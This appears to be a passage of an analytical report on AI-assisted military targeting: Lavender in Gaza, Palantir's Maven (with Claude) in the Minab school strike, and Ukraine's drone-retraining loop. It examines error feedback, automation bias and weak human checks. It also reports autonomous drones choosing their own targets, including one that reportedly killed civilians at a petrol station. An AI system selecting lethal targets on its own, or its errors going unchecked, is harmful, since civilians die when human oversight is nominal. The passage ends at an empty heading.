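| Program | What goes in | What comes out | What a person does, by the officers' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Surveillance data on residents | A score for each person | Checks that the target is a man |
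| The Gospel | The intelligence "pool" | Recommended buildings | Little public detail |
| Where's Daddy? | Names, many of them from Lavender | An alert when the person gets home | Marks the house for bombing |
| Casualty estimate | Pre-war residents and the share who have left the area | Expected civilian deaths | Compares the estimate with a permitted number |

### What the officers checked

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had picked someone. They only had to confirm that the target was male, for example by listening to his voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said that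 he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human".

This check catches few errors. Suppose Lavender flags 1,000 people, including 100 by mistake, and 10 of those 100 are women. The officer removes the women and approves 990 people, 90 of whom are still mistakes, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.1%. B. said most errors occurred because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and listening for a male voice can't detect that.

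The hand-checked sample was more useful because it compared the program's output with other intelligence, but its result depends on what the staff counted as correct. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. Such software is only as reliable as the labels in its training data, according to an analysis published by the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point.

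Lowering the threshold can also raise the error rate. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 10% of them are wrongly flagged. Suppose the lower threshold adds another 10,000 people, who resemble known militants less closely, and 40% of them are wrongly flagged. The combined error rate would be 25%, but a sample taken before the change would still show 10%. Multiplying 37,000 by 10% gives 3,700 people wrongly flagged, but this is a rough illustration and could easily be too low.

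### The military's account

The Israeli military says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. In a statement quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System 'Lavender' to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, it called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It told Abraham that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate under military directives and international law. It also said that officers assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and denied having a list of tens of thousands of people to kill.

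The military acknowledged in November 2023 "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Four days after Abraham's report appeared, a military spokesman defended Lavender as software for collecting and analysing information, according to *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (Schrader, 2024).

Much of this is compatible with the officers' testimony, since an army can require an independent examination that officers under pressure then skip. The denial is harder to reconcile with a talk that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him describing a system that can "locate dangerous people" from a list of people the military has already incriminated. The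 military could reply that the software only suggests candidates and an analyst identifies them. That defence would depend on how carefully analysts checked the names. The most useful evidence would be how often they rejected Lavender's names, but neither side gives a figure.

Later reporting added witnesses but did not settle the dispute. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, summarising a 2025 New York Times investigation, reports that the unit also used facial recognition and audio analysis, and that some misidentifications led to civilian casualties. In +972 Magazine's *NAZA* (2026), Abraham and Rachel Szor introduce their documentary of the same name, the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, and concluded that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. The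 military says it directs attacks only at military targets. Screen Daily notes that most of the film's revelations had already been published, and Abraham conducted the interviews himself, so the film is not a fully independent check on his earlier work.

The witnesses also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One officer told Abraham in 2024 that the army stopped bombing junior militants on a large scale within about two weeks. But others said the army adopted Lavender's lists after about two weeks, and tens of thousands of names went into the tracking software some weeks later. Abraham has since said in a podcast for +972 Magazine that for many months officers checked only the target's sex and the expected civilian deaths. According to his sources, the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets for strikes on homes by April 2024.

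### Three ways for outputs to return

An error rate of 10% is serious even if each error happens only once. The rate could grow if the program's mistakes were fed back into it, which might happen through training labels, links between people, or records of the dead.

Public evidence indicates that Unit 8200 uses feedback to improve software of this kind. In the IDF's *From Traffic Analysis to Artificial Intelligence*, three of the unit's officers describe a method in which a user supplies examples known to belong to terrorist cells and the software recommends others that behaved similarly. The user then rates the recommendations, which improves later results. The Jerusalem Post quotes the head of the AI centre describing much the same process. Israel Defense reports that the unit updated its system about 150 times during the fighting in May 2021, which lasted about ten days. At roughly 15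 updates a day, a mistake in the feedback could have spread quickly.

Such feedback is valuable if the user has examined the raw intelligence, but a rating from someone who has only heard a male voice mostly repeats the software's own answer. Neither Abraham's sources nor the Unit 8200 officers say that Lavender learned from 20-second approvals, so this part of the loop is an inference.

Links to other suspects are better documented. The head of the AI centre said that the software starts with known groups and calculates each group's "close circle" of personal connections. There is no public evidence that people flagged only by the software were added to those starting groups. If they were, one mistake could lead to others. Suppose the threshold is 80, and each flagged member of a WhatsApp group adds 4 points to everyone else in it. If the software wrongly flags one member, two others rise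 from 77 to 81 and are flagged too. The remaining members now have 12 extra points, so anyone who started above 68 is over the threshold without having done anything new.

The army's reported decision to stop checking whom some strikes had killed is the most troubling of the three, because those checks could have exposed mistakes. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether the target had died and who had died with him. Abraham's sources, in a part of his report reprinted by Green Social Thought, said that the army dropped this procedure for junior militants to save time. The air force reported whether the building had been destroyed, and the officers moved on. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family elsewhere before the bomb fell at 3 a.m. Two other families were in the building.

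It is unclear how the army labelled wrongly flagged men after their deaths. Ben Daniel (2026) writes in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that in January 2026 military officials reportedly accepted a death toll of around 70,000, and that the deputy chief of staff called all of the dead "terrorists". But the +972 podcast also mentions an internal intelligence database, revealed by Abraham, implying that 83% of the dead were civilians, so at least one military record seems not to have counted everyone as a combatant. Neither the statement nor the database shows which label the wrongly flagged men received, and there is no public evidence that records of the dead became training data for Lavender.

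The officers did describe a different loop, one that requires no retraining. Strikes used up the list of targets, commanders demanded more, and officers lowered the threshold, which refilled the list. Another officer said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. This loop can keep the number of targets steady while the share of mistakes rises, because nothing in it measures whether the targets are correct.

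### A hypothetical thousand names

The following example is invented, and there is no public evidence that it happened in Gaza. Suppose software flags 1,000 people as militants, of whom 900 are militants and 100 are not. An army strikes all of them and records each person under the software's label. An evaluator who compares the software's output with these records will find that all 1,000 match, and will measure its accuracy as 100% when it is really 90%. If developers then train the next version on the records, the 100 people who were wrongly flagged will be included as examples of militants.

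A hundred mistakes can affect the next version of the software even when they make up a small share of its data, because the software tends to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Suppose the developers already had 4,000 examples, in which the only mistakes were 20 civil defence workers labelled as militants. Adding the 1,000 new records brings the total to 120 mistakes in 5,000 examples, or 2.4%. If 60 of the 100 new mistakes are also civil defence workers, the next version will be trained on 80 examples, rather than 20, that link a rescue worker's pattern of calls to militancy.

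An independent check would reveal the problem. If investigators choose 100 of the 1,000 people at random and use other evidence to establish who they were, they will find about 10 mistakes and correctly estimate the accuracy at 90%. They still won't know which 90 of the other 900 labels are wrong. The developers could safely train on the 100 people the investigators had identified, with the 10 mistakes relabelled, and leave out the other 900, whose labels only record what the old software had concluded.

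### Whether approval amounted to control

Lavender counts as a decision support system because a person approves each strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* argues that such software can also protect civilians. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert interviewed in the article, says the software can help officers choose a weapon and a direction of attack that spare neighbouring buildings. The article also points out that Abraham's own report describes an estimate of civilian deaths as a condition for bombing.

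Some of the officers defended the system on other grounds. B. trusted a statistical process more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another said that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so an army has to accept some mistakes. Angry people do make bad decisions, but B. gives no error rate for the older method. That method also produced far fewer targets, so a 10% error rate among a few dozen senior commanders would mean a handful of mistakes.

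The limit on civilian deaths did restrain the officers at times. B. complained that when it fell from 15 to five for each junior militant, it became very difficult to attack a man whose whole family was at home. But the limit was no check on whether the man was a militant, and it was applied to a crude estimate of how many people were in the house. The software took the number who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half had left, it counted five people in a house where ten had lived.

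But families usually leave together, so such a house is more likely to contain ten people or none than five. The army also struck when its tracking software indicated the target had come home, which makes an empty house less likely. With a limit of five, officers could approve the strike and kill twice as many civilians as the rules allowed. The sources said that the army did not watch the houses to check the estimates, and that it once bombed a house without knowing several families were hiding there.

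Critics reply that approval means little when there are so many targets. In the first 35 days of the war, up to 10 November 2023, Israeli forces hit 15,000 targets of all kinds by the army's own count, or more than 400 a day. Ben Daniel argues that when officers approve targets in seconds, their signatures show very little about who is being killed or why. Each strike may look legally defensible on its own while the total is enormous. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

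If the officers' testimony is accurate, they had only nominal control over individual names. The army had told them to rely on the machine, so automation bias alone does not explain their approvals. The lack of time was also avoidable. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. A hundred analysts, each spending an hour per name, would need about 46 shifts. Reviews that long would have slowed the bombing considerably, but few of these people can have posed a threat as immediate as a missile in flight, since most were at home with their families when the army struck.

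People did control the campaign as a whole. They chose the threshold, decided to strike men in their homes, set how many civilians could die, and stopped checking who had been killed. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the strikes can be traced to the commanders who made those choices knowing that about one name in ten was wrong. Tracking failed for the men on the list, because an officer who checked only that the target was male would have approved the strike whether or not the target was a fighter. Even the tracing is incomplete, because the officer who added 1,200 people to the tracking software said that nobody senior made such decisions.

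## The Maven system and the Minab school strike in Iran

In Gaza, the danger was that a program's mistakes might be fed back into it as data. Mistakes can also persist because no feedback corrects them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children. American records still listed the site as a military facility, although a fence had separated it from the neighbouring naval base for about ten years.

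### From sensor data to a proposed strike

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how it works. Maven brings together satellite images, radar data, reports from human sources and other feeds. It can suggest targets, rank them, and recommend munitions and fuel for each attack. A planner then assembles the strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. Because people still decide whether to attack, Maven is a decision support system, not an autonomous weapon.

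At the start of the war, Maven included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Albergotti reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it also suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to a New York Times report carried in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, Claude does not directly create targets. It works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The New York Times had spoken to officials who knew about the military's inquiry, so its version is probably more reliable, and The Decoder may have attributed the whole system's output to Claude. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that the Pentagon has since replaced Claude after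 a dispute over Anthropic's safeguards.

With Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000. The 86-second average does not measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked in parallel and some targets had been on lists for years.

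Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the time a person spends on each strike has fallen from about four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and planning a strike is not the same as verifying a target. Still, people who spend hours on a site have more chances to notice that something is wrong with it.

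### How the record went out of date

The missiles hit the school at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which, according to Just Security, only the United States is known to have used in this war. Satellite images reviewed in NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggest that the school was hit as part of a precision attack on the neighbouring military complex, so the missiles seem to have hit the locations the planners selected.

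O'Connor gives 156 people killed in the strike, including 120 children, while a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 182. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016 and that nearby watchtowers disappeared. By 2018, images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that staff reviewed the building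 several times afterwards without updating its entry in the database.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees both, had for years given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles and countries such as China. When President Trump made the navy a main target of the war, planners needed records that had been a low priority.

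Some accounts, such as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, describe the failure more harshly. If the 2019 note was the only warning, "ignored" is the wrong word, because the note never reached the commanders. The fault would then be in how the military's databases were connected, and telling commanders to pay more attention would not fix it.

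### A stale input, a weak check or a software error

The strike could have happened because the record was out of date, because the people who reviewed it checked it badly, or because the software malfunctioned. More than one of these explanations could be true, but each would require different evidence and a different fix.

| Possible fault | Evidence that would establish it | Public evidence so far |
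|---|---|---|
| Stale input | The target record as it stood on 27 February, with the dates of its images and edits | Strong: images show a separate school, and officials say the records still called it military |
| Weak human check | Logs of who reviewed the site, for how long and with which images | Partial: anonymous officials describe too much trust in Maven |
| Software error | A rerun of the same version of Maven on the same data | None |

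The evidence that the record was stale is good because part of it comes from outside the American military, in commercial satellite images that show the fence. The claims about the human check depend much more on people who took part in, or heard about, one internal review. Several news organisations have reported those claims, but their sources may be the same few officials.

According to Albergotti, reviewers are supposed to look over each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. The comparison is therefore run only when a reviewer already suspects a change. A separate process for vetting the underlying intelligence is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable,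 but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported another problem with the check, citing people involved in the Pentagon's review. Maven had included the school site among its recommendations for the first day, and some staff at Central Command, which ran the American campaign, trusted those recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the investigation, adds that some of these staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

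If both accounts are accurate, the staff relied on the software for a check that its maker did not think it performed. This resembles the failure of tracing that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which programmers and commanders each leave part of the judgement to the other.

Palantir's denial could be correct in a narrow sense. Investigators could check by rerunning Maven on the data it had that day. If it again presents the site as a naval facility because every connected record lists it as one, the software worked as designed. If the school appeared in a connected document but a language model left it out of its summary, the software made an error. A rerun would not settle whether the design was good enough, since a program can meet its specification and still fail to warn that an image is seven years old. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence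 behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that such a warning was feasible, though it does not prove that Maven malfunctioned.

Planners might have attacked the same building without AI, because the base had probably been on a target list for years, according to Albergotti's sources. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the error, because software can compare more images than people can, and even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But this holds only if someone connects the software to outside sources, since a system that reads only the official database will repeat any errors in it.

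The Pentagon holds most of the evidence that could settle these questions. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and on 19 May its commander said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November 2026.

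### When results are inferred

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) explains how such an error could go unnoticed even after a strike. Annett and Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University, write about military AI in general, not Minab. A targeting system turns a complicated place into data, and a commander uses that data to make decisions. If the military then uses the same data systems to judge the effects of the strike, it infers the outcome instead of observing it. Commanders may come to measure success by how well results fit the system's picture of the world, and a mistake in that picture can remain uncorrected after every strike based on it.

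Suppose a record describes a building as a naval headquarters. A missile hits it, and a satellite image the next day shows a collapsed roof. An analyst writes "naval headquarters destroyed". The analyst can see the collapsed roof in the image but has taken the words "naval headquarters" from the old record, and the rubble would look much the same if the building had been a school.

Evidence can test a record only if it would probably have looked different had the record been wrong. In probability theory, the odds after seeing a piece of evidence are

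new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the building is a school than if it is a headquarters. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose such records are right 99% of the time, so the odds that the building is a school start at 1 to 99.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a school | Probability of a school |
|---|---|---|---|
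| The target record alone | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| A collapsed roof | 1 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| A playground in an older image | 50 | 50 to 99 | 34% |
| A business listing for a school | 20 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

A thousand images of collapsed roofs would leave the probability at 1%. Two pieces of outside evidence, the playground and the listing, raise it to 91%, and neither is secret. The calculation assumes that the two are independent, which is reasonable if one comes from a satellite and the other from a local directory.

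Annett and Giordano recommend continuous validation against conditions on the ground. They admit that this takes up some of the time AI saves, which gives busy commanders a reason to skip it. Their essay contains no measurements, so it cannot show how often armies mistake inference for observation. They also link the problem to increasingly autonomous AI, whereas the record in Minab came from a manually maintained database older than most of its users. Software made it easier to act on such records quickly, but the records were unreliable long before Maven.

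Counting strikes can mislead commanders in a similar way. Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted by O'Connor, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of attacks with military success. In July the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

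### Correction before and after a strike

Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster.

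Damage assessment, the check made after a strike, is the last step in the US Air Force's sequence for attacking a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An assessor might ask whether the weapon hit its aim point and whether the building is still usable. At Minab, the answers would have made the strike look successful. To discover the mistake, an assessor also has to ask what the building was and who was inside, and look for the answers outside the target record, in sources such as witnesses, hospital records, local video and news reports. The Israeli army reportedly stopped making this kind of check for junior militants in Gaza.

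The assessment works as feedback only if its result changes later decisions. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the American military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of a school. That was too late for the children in Minab, but about 12,000 of the month's strikes were still to come. Suppose a tenth of those targets were chosen using images more than five years old. If each target took an hour to check, 50 analysts could have compared all 1,200 with fresh images in three eight-hour days, while the bombing of better-documented targets continued. It is not publicly known whether Central Command did anything like this.

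The agency responsible for the database may not have learned much from the strike either. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon delayed reviewing the intelligence involved. Assessors also need to be free to report bad news. Egypt Independent notes that the administration had fired the DIA's director after an agency analysis undercut Trump's claims about how effective American strikes had been.

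Re-checking a building's use before attacking it is the only correction that could have saved the school. Suppose 1% of listed military sites become civilian each year. If nobody re-checks the list, the share of wrong entries after *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 68 in every 1,000 after seven years. If analysts re-check every site once a year and catch 80% of the wrong entries, the number eventually varies between 2 or 3 in every 1,000 just after each check and about 12 just before the next.

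Maven's users already had a tool that could have helped. In 2025, Palantir demonstrated a "collateral concern check", which searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The user chooses the radius and the sources, but must include the military's No Strike List of protected sites. That list can be out of date too. If nobody had added the school to it, searching the list alone would have missed the school, but also searching public maps or business listings might have found it. No public account establishes whether anyone ran the check for Minab.

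Few people could have asked for such a search. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

More checking slows strikes down. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that strikes on Islamic State in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve in 2015, because some required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. He also believes that restrictive rules let the Taliban's leader escape early in the Afghan war, and doubts that such tools would suit a war with thousands of targets a day. His objection is much stronger for people and vehicles that may be gone within the hour than for a building that had stood in the same place for years, which analysts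 could have checked at any time before the war began.

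## Retraining drones on combat footage in Ukraine

The record of the school in Minab stayed wrong because nobody updated it. Ukraine's armed forces have deliberately built a loop that constantly supplies new data for their drones' recognition models. Drones film the front, people label the footage with some help from software, developers train models on it, and the next drones carry those models. This helps Ukraine keep up with the enemy's changing decoys and camouflage, but one model's mistakes can pass into the next model's training data.

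### Five million labelled frames

The loop began in 2022 with volunteers who labelled footage from fixed cameras beside main roads, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine, their vehicles stopped passing the cameras, and the models trained on that footage became less useful. The volunteers, who became the defence ministry's Avengers team, switched to drone footage, in which vehicles appear at every size and angle. The team is part of the project behind DELTA, a system that puts reports from drones, sensors and soldiers on a shared digital map.

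Ukraine has far more drone video than anyone could label. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) reports that over 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air and collect many terabytes every day. Gizmodo's older *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI* mentions more than two million hours of video in a single non-profit archive. The labelled part is much smaller. In August 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* put it at 5 million frames, mostly from DELTA. At 30 frames a second, that is about 46 hours of continuous video.

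The frames come from tens of thousands of flights, so the dataset holds at most a few hundred per flight on average. Whoever or whatever picks those frames strongly influences what the models learn. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that in his experience the quality of the labels is "far more important than the quality of the model itself". The founder of a German AI company credited his system's performance to quantity as well as quality.

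Ukrainian companies can apply to use the ministry's training platform, Avengers Labs, if they have no ties to Russia and are not under sanctions. More than 100 already train models on Brave1 Dataroom, another store of combat data, which the government created with Palantir (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). Britain became the first foreign partner on Avengers Labs under the August 2026 agreement (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*), and up to 12 British defence firms may use it (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). Russia is building a similar service. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) that more than 40 organisations have joined.

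Outside developers submit their code to the platform, which trains the model on Ukraine's footage inside a protected system. They cannot copy data out of that system, officials explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. This protects information about Ukrainian positions and tactics, but it probably also makes it harder for a British buyer to find out who or what labelled the frames.

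### From guiding a drone to choosing its target

The simplest use of these models is terminal guidance, which steers a drone through its final approach. CSIS describes a $50 to $100 module, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, that contains a camera and a small computer. The pilot flies towards a target, such as a truck, and flips a switch when it appears in the zoomed part of the picture. A red square closes around the truck and the software takes over. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline.

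This is a fast closed loop, because each movement of the drone changes the next frame. The neural network helps prevent a common failure in which a tracker searches each frame for what it followed in the last one and gradually drifts from the target, such as a truck, to a nearby bush. Since the guidance runs on board, the drone can continue when jamming cuts the pilot's link. In early 2025, CSIS reported that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%.

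Recognition models also find targets. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry doesn't say how often the system marks something that is not a target.

The models have also taken over more of the decision to attack. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones generally needed an operator to identify targets. By August 2026, the Ukrainian ministry listed two common uses of models trained on its data. In one, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself on the final approach. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic includes attacking, the drone is an autonomous weapon system.

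An official at the ministry told UNITED24 Media that AI recommends an attack but the operator decides. That describes the first use well, but in the second, the only human decision may be where to send the drone and what it is allowed to attack there. *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, reports that one brigade has Bumblebee drones that work with or without a pilot. It also reports that a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, and that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had selected its own target. The reported analysis does not establish whether the software mistook the station for something military or its makers had allowed such targets.

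### How a model's outputs reach the next training set

The cycle, mostly as CSIS described it in early 2025, runs as follows:

1. Drones send live video to VEZHA, DELTA's streaming service.
2. Software ranks the streams by how much is happening in them and puts flights over nearly empty fields at the bottom.
3. Operators watch the streams and log what they see, such as a tank's position, with growing help from automatic detection.
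4. Labellers mark objects in selected frames, following common standards.
5. Developers pick out footage that resembles what their own drone will film and train a small model on it.
6. The Avengers team tests models on separate images, which include tanks in bushes and under anti-drone nets.
7. Units fly with the new model, the enemy adapts, and developers retrain.

Automatic labels are the most obvious way for a model's mistakes to enter training data. The Avengers team set out to build models that would help people annotate footage, because there was too much to label by hand. If software draws the first box and a tired volunteer only confirms it, many of the software's errors will survive. No public account establishes how many of the 5 million frames were first labelled by software. DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026) reports that an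 American company is offering that footage pre-labelled, which raises the same question.

Choosing which footage to save can distort the training data even when every label is right. Suppose 1,000 enemy vehicles are near the front, 800 in the open and 200 under camouflage. A model detects 720 (90%) of the first group and 40 (20%) of the second. If the army saves footage only of the vehicles the model detected, camouflaged ones will make up about 5% of the new data instead of 20%. If the next model therefore detects only 10% of camouflaged vehicles, but still 90% of those in the open, the camouflaged share falls below 3%. Police who patrol where they have already recorded crime create the same problem, because they gather no evidence from the places they don't patrol.

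CSIS does not say that Ukraine discards low-ranked streams, so the example shows a risk rather than a known fault. The ministry says it adds data with "practical value in combat conditions", which probably favours footage that contains targets. But a model also needs footage of tractors, ambulances and empty barns to learn what not to target. The ministry's published list of what the frames show includes only military targets, though the full dataset may well include other things.

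When jamming cuts the link and a drone finishes its attack alone, it may send back no video of what it hit. Unless a second drone films the result, these strikes, which are the most autonomous, provide the least evidence of the drone's mistakes.

Air defence has a similar gap. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones to listen for drones and missiles. CSIS reports that many radars stay off until Zvook detects something, because radar signals attract Russian attacks. While they are off, these radars cannot record drones that the microphones miss.

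### Why a model's own labels reinforce its errors

The effect of self-labelling follows from how training works. Suppose a model gives each image a probability *p* of showing a military vehicle. In the standard method, each training step changes the model's underlying score for that image in proportion to

*y* − *p*

where *y* is 1 if the label is "military" and 0 if it is "civilian". Take a civilian van to which the model gives a 60% chance of being military. If a person labels it correctly, the difference is −0.6 and training lowers the score. If the model's own best guess becomes the label, the difference is +0.4 and training raises it. With a step size of one, the probability climbs from 60% to 69%, then 75%, then 80%, although the model has received no new evidence about the van.

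*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo et al., 2020) showed that image classifiers trained this way overfit to their own wrong labels. Including a minimum number of human-labelled images in every batch helped reduce the problem.

Self-labelling can also improve a model. Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, had a model label 300 million photographs, then trained a larger model on those and the original human-labelled set. The larger model beat the previous best accuracy on a standard test by two percentage points. This works when the labelling errors are random. If a model mislabels one van in ten at random, the nine correct labels outweigh the wrong one. But when it mislabels every van with a roof rack, the labels for those vans are all wrong in the same way, and nothing in the data contradicts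 them.

These results apply fairly directly to combat footage because they concern labels on real images. Conditions are worse in a war, though, because errors are more likely to be systematic when one side uses decoys to try to cause them, and the human labels that would correct those errors go out of date.

### Why rare cases disappear

The better-known danger is model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on text written by an earlier model, used the new model to write text for the next one, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive nonsense.

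Chance alone can cause the first stage. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows an ambulance, and a perfectly accurate image generator produces 1,000 images to train its successor. The probability that none of them shows an ambulance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor is trained without any images of ambulances and cannot generate any for the model after it. Common objects such as trucks are very unlikely to disappear this way.

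Shumailov and colleagues mostly replaced the old data at each step. When they kept 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, then showed how much depends on keeping everything. In a simple linear model, if each generation's data replaces the last, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error after one. If the new data joins the old, the error is multiplied by

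1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds about 1.65. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original in the first case and less than twice the original in the second. Experiments with text, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

Ukraine's loop differs from those in both studies because its images come from cameras. Photographs of real tanks do not degrade with retraining, so collapse in the strict sense threatens only developers who fill gaps in their data with generated pictures. The closest equivalent in real footage occurs when selection leaves camouflaged vehicles out of the training data, which has a different cause but also removes rare cases first.

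Keeping old data is a weaker remedy here than in the laboratory. Frames from 2023 still show what an ambulance looks like, but they cannot include a decoy that Russia introduced last month. Keeping the old frames also leaves any wrong labels on them uncorrected.

Ukraine's approach has one major advantage over the Israeli and American systems used in Gaza and Iran: people can check its labels against stored video. It is hard to tell from a person's score or a database entry alone whether it is right. As long as the army keeps the footage, people can discard a bad label years later and label the video again.

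### Checks on the retraining loop

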